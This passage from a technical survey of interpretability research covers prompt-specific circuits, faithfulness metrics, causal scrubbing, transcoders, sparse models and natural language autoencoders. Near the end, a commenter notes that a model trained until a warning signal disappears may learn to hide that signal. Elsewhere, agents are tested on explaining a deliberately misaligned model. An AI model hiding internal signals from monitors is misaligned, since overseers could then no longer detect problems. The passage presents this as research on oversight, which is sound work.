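This gives a separate circuit for every prompt, and the method needs to run the model only once. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the average circuit has 85 components and 154 connections. An explainer then labels each signal based on the token pairs where it is strongest. A label counts as interpretable if a judge model accepts it significantly more often for such pairs than for random ones. By this fairly low standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

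The circuits differed systematically from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, they fell into two clusters by the order of the names. In Pythia, they depended more on the wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

Head 9.9, one of GPT-2's name movers, is important in both clusters but receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name of the pair. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the explainer labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because of it. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so this signal can't identify it, and the head relies instead on vaguer signals about parallel and repeated structure. Kissane and colleagues had already found that the model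 tracks whether the repeated name comes before or after "and", and these circuits suggest how it uses similar information.

"Name mover" is a correct label for head 9.9 on both prompts. It describes what the head does with the name it attends to, but not the two ways the model determines which name that is. Averaging over all prompts, as most circuit studies do, would merge these two mechanisms.

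A test of another model, mGPT, in four languages gave a similar result. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, so the model used many of the same heads in each language but partly different signals.

ACC++ explains attention, which neuron graphs take as given, but it does not explain the MLP layers as neuron graphs do. When a signal comes from an MLP layer, ACC++ does not trace what caused it.

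### The score depends on the ablation

Prompt-specific circuits also make faithfulness scores harder to interpret, because the scores are averages over many prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much the scores depend on the measurement method. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

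Miller and colleagues mainly examined the IOI circuit, which kept 87% of the full model's logit difference in Wang and colleagues' test. They varied that test one choice at a time. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from another text instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token instead of leaving the circuit's heads intact at the tokens where they matter. Scores rose when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, with specific connections at specific tokens, had a median score well over 100%.

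Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Take two invented prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.0 | 89% or 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues calculated their score by dividing the average logit differences, which gives 89% here. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 137.5%. That the circuit is well off on both prompts is not apparent from either figure. Scores on the real prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. They were consistently higher for one order of the names than for the other, as one might expect if GPT-2 uses a different circuit for each.

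Some of these differences arise because the ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program, so they know exactly how it works. It calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its heads needs the position of each token, which is the same for every text. Setting the connection that carries this information to zero breaks the model, which suggests that the connection belongs in the circuit. But it doesn't belong if the test is to replace its value with the one from another text, because that changes nothing.

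Both results are right because the two ablation methods test different things. In the IOI task, ablating with zeros would find a circuit that includes the components that make the model produce a name at all, while ablating with averages finds only the components that determine which name it produces. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researchers say what they ablated, how, and on which prompts.

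### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if everyone agreed on one test, more than one circuit might pass it perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in networks small enough to test every possible circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every subset of the network as a circuit and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

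Each of these circuits also allowed many sets of labels. They tried to describe every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and counted the descriptions that were consistent with its activations. An invented neuron shows why there can be several:

| Inputs | Activation | "Active" means above 0.5 | "Active" means above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
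| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Label | | OR | AND |

On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels, giving over 45,000 explanations of one tiny network. Most of these are incompatible, differing on what the neurons compute or which neurons matter. More than one explanation also passed a stricter test, which changes the neurons and checks whether the output changes as predicted. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

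It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. XOR has only four cases, so different circuits can easily get all of them right in different ways. A language model handles far more varied input, and fewer circuits may pass a test on all of it. But the one larger network that Méloux and colleagues examined, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue, reasonably, that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should have to show why. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because needing one more neuron doesn't make an explanation wrong.

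Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. To make a model say "Sacramento", a researcher needs only one group of features that reliably has that effect, even if another group would work as well. The choice of circuit matters more for predicting how the model will behave on new prompts, because two circuits that match on every tested prompt can differ on the next one.

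## Could descriptions stand in for the whole model?

If the descriptions of a model's components were complete and correct, a researcher could delete every head and neuron, work out each one's output from the descriptions, and still get the original model's predictions. This is the strictest standard for a set of descriptions. A label like "related to law" fails this standard because it doesn't specify a number to replace the neuron's output.

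Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests he and others can come up with. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, which replace only part of the model or keep some of the original calculation. Hayes and colleagues, for example, replaced some heads' attention weights with programs but kept those heads' OV parts.

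### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) treats a description as a claim about what a component can ignore. If a head depends only on the previous token, everything else it receives could come from a different text without changing the model's behaviour. The researcher makes every swap the description allows and measures how much worse the model predicts.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this test to a small model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. Two heads in the second layer are induction heads. The researchers took web text and cut it off after tokens where induction is often useful. On these texts, the model's loss is 0.160. It rises to 0.213 if the two induction heads receive a random other text. The difference, 0.053, measures what the heads contribute, and a description is scored by how much of it survives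 the swaps:

share recovered = (0.213 − loss with the swaps) / 0.053.

According to the standard description, an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on what the previous-token head copied from one place back, and its value only on the token it attends to. With all three claims applied together, the loss was about 0.194, so the description recovered 35%. The researchers then refined it four times. They tested each version on the queries, keys and values separately and then on all of them together:

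| What the induction heads may depend on | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard description | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the real attention patterns of the previous-token head and of heads that look for copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
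| As in the third row, but treating the copy-seeking heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Both heads were correctly called "induction heads", but the usual account of how such heads work explained only about a third of their contribution. Some of the researchers who did the original work on induction heads had guessed roughly that figure in advance.

A higher score does not always mean a better description. A description in which everything matters allows no swaps, so it recovers 100%. The version that scored 91% left several first-layer heads untouched, and the researchers were unhappy that they had claimed so little. Their last version scored lower but described more of what those heads do.

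Causal scrubbing is also easier to pass than the strictest standard, because the heads' own weights still do the calculation and the description determines only which inputs keep their original values.

### How errors might build up

Suppose someone describes every layer of a 12-layer model, and each description keeps 95% of what matters in its layer. If the losses are independent and multiply, the whole set keeps 0.95¹², or 54%. A set for an 80-layer model such as Llama 3.1 70B would keep less than 2%. For the 12-layer set to keep 90%, each description would need to keep 99.1%.

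The induction results fit this rule closely. Multiplying the separate scores for queries, keys and values gives 36%, 63%, 77%, 92% and 86% for the five rows of the table, while the measured scores were 35%, 62%, 76%, 91% and 86%. But multiplication suits induction heads well because they need the right query, key and value at the same time. Different layers may depend on each other less.

Errors in a real model can do less damage than the rule predicts. Much of the information in the residual stream passes through a layer unchanged, so a bad description of that layer does not affect that information. An error may also point in a direction that has no effect on later components, or another error may cancel it. Self-repair can make up for some of what is missing.

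Replacing many components with their descriptions at once can do more damage than separate tests suggest. If an early layer's output is slightly wrong, later layers receive inputs unlike those used to test their descriptions. If several descriptions share the same error, its effects add up instead of averaging out. Redundancy can hide the problem, because useless descriptions of a head and its backup can each seem to preserve 100% of performance when tested separately, even though replacing both heads removes the function they share.

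### Replacing the MLP layers

Anthropic's attribution graphs come from a large attempt to run a model on more readable parts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network of features that replaces the MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The attention layers stay as they are.

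With ten million features, the substitute for an 18-layer test model chose the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers used only prompts on which the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The match rate on ordinary text could be higher because it includes easier tokens. The transcoder's reconstruction error, averaged over the layers, was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

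To study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing amounts back in and freeze the attention weights, so that the substitute matches the original exactly. Because these steps guarantee the match, it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether they do by making the same change to both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the substitute's effects could end up badly wrong.

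Sometimes the errors hide what a researcher wants to explain. When Claude refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. Gaps like this help explain why Lindsey and colleagues found only about a quarter of their graphs satisfying.

A substitute can also produce the right output by a different route from the model's. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of transcoders, one per layer, shows a chain of seven steps through "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version reduces this chain to features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but hides how "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose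 mechanism is known. The transcoder replaced a calculation with several steps with a sum of one-step calculations, and the usual penalty for active features encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

All of these figures are for features, not for their labels. The substitute calculates each feature's activation from trained weights, and replacing those numbers with predictions from a label would add another error. Ameisen and colleagues saw how large that error can be when they studied addition, where they could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The tests showed that they had mislabelled several features after reading text examples. One that was active when adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 had looked like a feature for any sum ending in 5. They doubt that their labels for vaguer subjects, such as refusals,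 are any better. Replacing the attention layers too, as Lorsa does, would add more error.

### Training models with fewer connections

Researchers can train a model that is easier to describe instead of improving the descriptions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

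The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else was fixed at its average over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Removing the smaller circuits badly damaged performance.

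The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the other neuron as its value, so it copies the type of mark and the model closes the string correctly.

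Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all tokens so far, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This description implies that long lists should cause mistakes. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is below the 0.1 that a single open bracket gives among 10. The model did fail on longer nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The prediction is better evidence for the description than a good score on the original task, because the researchers derived it from the mechanism and it could have been wrong.

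These models are easier to understand, but Gao and colleagues call them extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. The team has not managed to keep circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in these small models, a researcher needed about a day to explain each circuit, and the team did this for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple. Some of the nodes in these circuits also had other uses in ordinary code.

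*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one by one, which is not true of an ordinary model such as Pythia-70M. However, one weight may take part in several circuits and contribute differently to each.

A description of a sparse model does not automatically apply to the models people use. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back. The training aimed to let a run switch between the two models partway and still give the ordinary model's predictions. If this works on a larger scale, researchers could use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one, but the results are preliminary.

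### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition keeps the original model and looks for better units in its weights. It writes the weights as a sum of parts, W = W₁ + W₂ + …, and trains the parts so that the model needs only a few of them on any one text. If W₁ completes French verbs and W₂ closes brackets, for example, removing W₂ should change nothing on French prose. Unlike singular value decomposition, parameter decomposition takes into account which parts the model needs on which texts.

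Unlike transcoders, this approach leaves almost nothing over for an error node, because training forces the parts to add up to the original weights. A part can also span several components, which is useful when attention heads share a function.

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a version of the method in early 2025. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, but it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for larger ones. A second version, later that year, needed less computation and was more stable, and the researchers demonstrated it on slightly larger models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses a related idea to find circuits. The toy results are encouraging because the right answer was known, but they don't show whether the parts of a large language model's weights would be few enough, or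 simple enough, to describe.

### Describing a whole activation

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe the entire residual stream at one token and one layer, rather than individual components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor must rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Both first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model might be "thinking" at that point in a text. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for accurate reconstructions.

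The score is the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always gives the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs activations perfectly. Scores were about 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished autoencoders.

The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's text referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the model began its answer, which led the team to faulty training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. In a separate test, AI agents had to explain a deliberately misaligned model's behavior. Agents with an autoencoder could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

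#### Can the text replace the activation?

The team also tested whether editing the descriptions would change the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description of the activation at the line break mentions "rabbit", the word that later completes the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two activations to the residual stream. With a strong enough change, "rabbit" disappeared and the couplet most often ended in "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time.

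They then replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, which is closer to the strictest standard. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they used an autoencoder for the layer in which earlier work had located the planning. A description can sometimes stand in for one activation at one token, but nobody has shown that descriptions can do so throughout a model.

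#### A good reconstruction from false sentences

The reconstruction score also doesn't show that the sentences are true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear classifiers were better than his system at recognising what the same activations contained.

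*How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the usual way and one that started from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 0.70 of the variance and the second 0.68, so starting from false descriptions hardly affected reconstruction. But 99.3% of the second autoencoder's statements were implausible. In the normal one, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, while the reconstructions improved.

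Part of the explanation is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and this word carries much of the information. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers that last word, still reached 0.67. The experiment also used a small model and little training data. Anthropic's descriptions for Opus 4.6 are more accurate but far from reliable. About 64% of their claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about names and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes that recur at several tokens and checking them by other means.

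Bazzani and Mossing (2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*) improved the method by letting the verbalizer read several layers and earlier tokens, and by rewarding true claims near the end of training. Rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague. The descriptions contain information that the model can't easily report. For example, Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay, with almost every wording of the question. But on some tests, including one for hidden steps in mathematics, the descriptions got worse after the first 100 of 500 training rounds, even though reconstruction kept improving.

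The method takes far more compute than reading a label. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token text at a single layer means generating about five million tokens. The descriptions also leave out how the model works. They may indicate that the model is representing a rabbit, but not which heads and neurons produced that representation.

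### Complete or partial understanding?

None of these methods meets the strictest standard, and researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes research that seeks complete mechanistic understanding from research that uses partial explanations pragmatically.

Gao argues for full understanding. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values, which gives a little information at a time and can mislead. A real debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. He thinks steady progress is possible because researchers can measure how simple and how faithful their circuits are. The IOI circuit from 2022 used 26 whole attention heads and left the MLP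 layers unexplained, whereas his team's sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. He acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair, because his team trained its models to be simple. He also concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for the pragmatic approach in 2025. They proposed starting from a concrete problem, choosing a task that measures progress on it, and judging an explanation by whether it helps more than simpler methods do. The best argument for this approach is that it gives a clear answer now. If a linear classifier detects something better than an elaborate description does, as in Chalnev's experiment, researchers can simply use the classifier.

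A commenter on Gao's post objects more basically to his goal, arguing that certainty about an explanation requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could make it wrong, and that a large model contains too much detail for a person to do that. Very strong evidence is also hard to get, because self-repair and heads that work against the answer make even approximate arguments unreliable. Another commenter defends Gao by pointing to a weakness of partial methods. If developers train a model until a warning signal disappears, the model may learn to hide the signal while the problem remains, and someone who understands the mechanism has a better chance of noticing.

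The Russian answers from Opus 4.6 show why the choice of standard matters. Anthropic used the autoencoder's text to find the faulty training data, so the text passes a pragmatic test. Someone trying to reverse-engineer the model would still have most of the work left, because the text does not identify the components that inferred a Russian-speaking user or explain how they did it.
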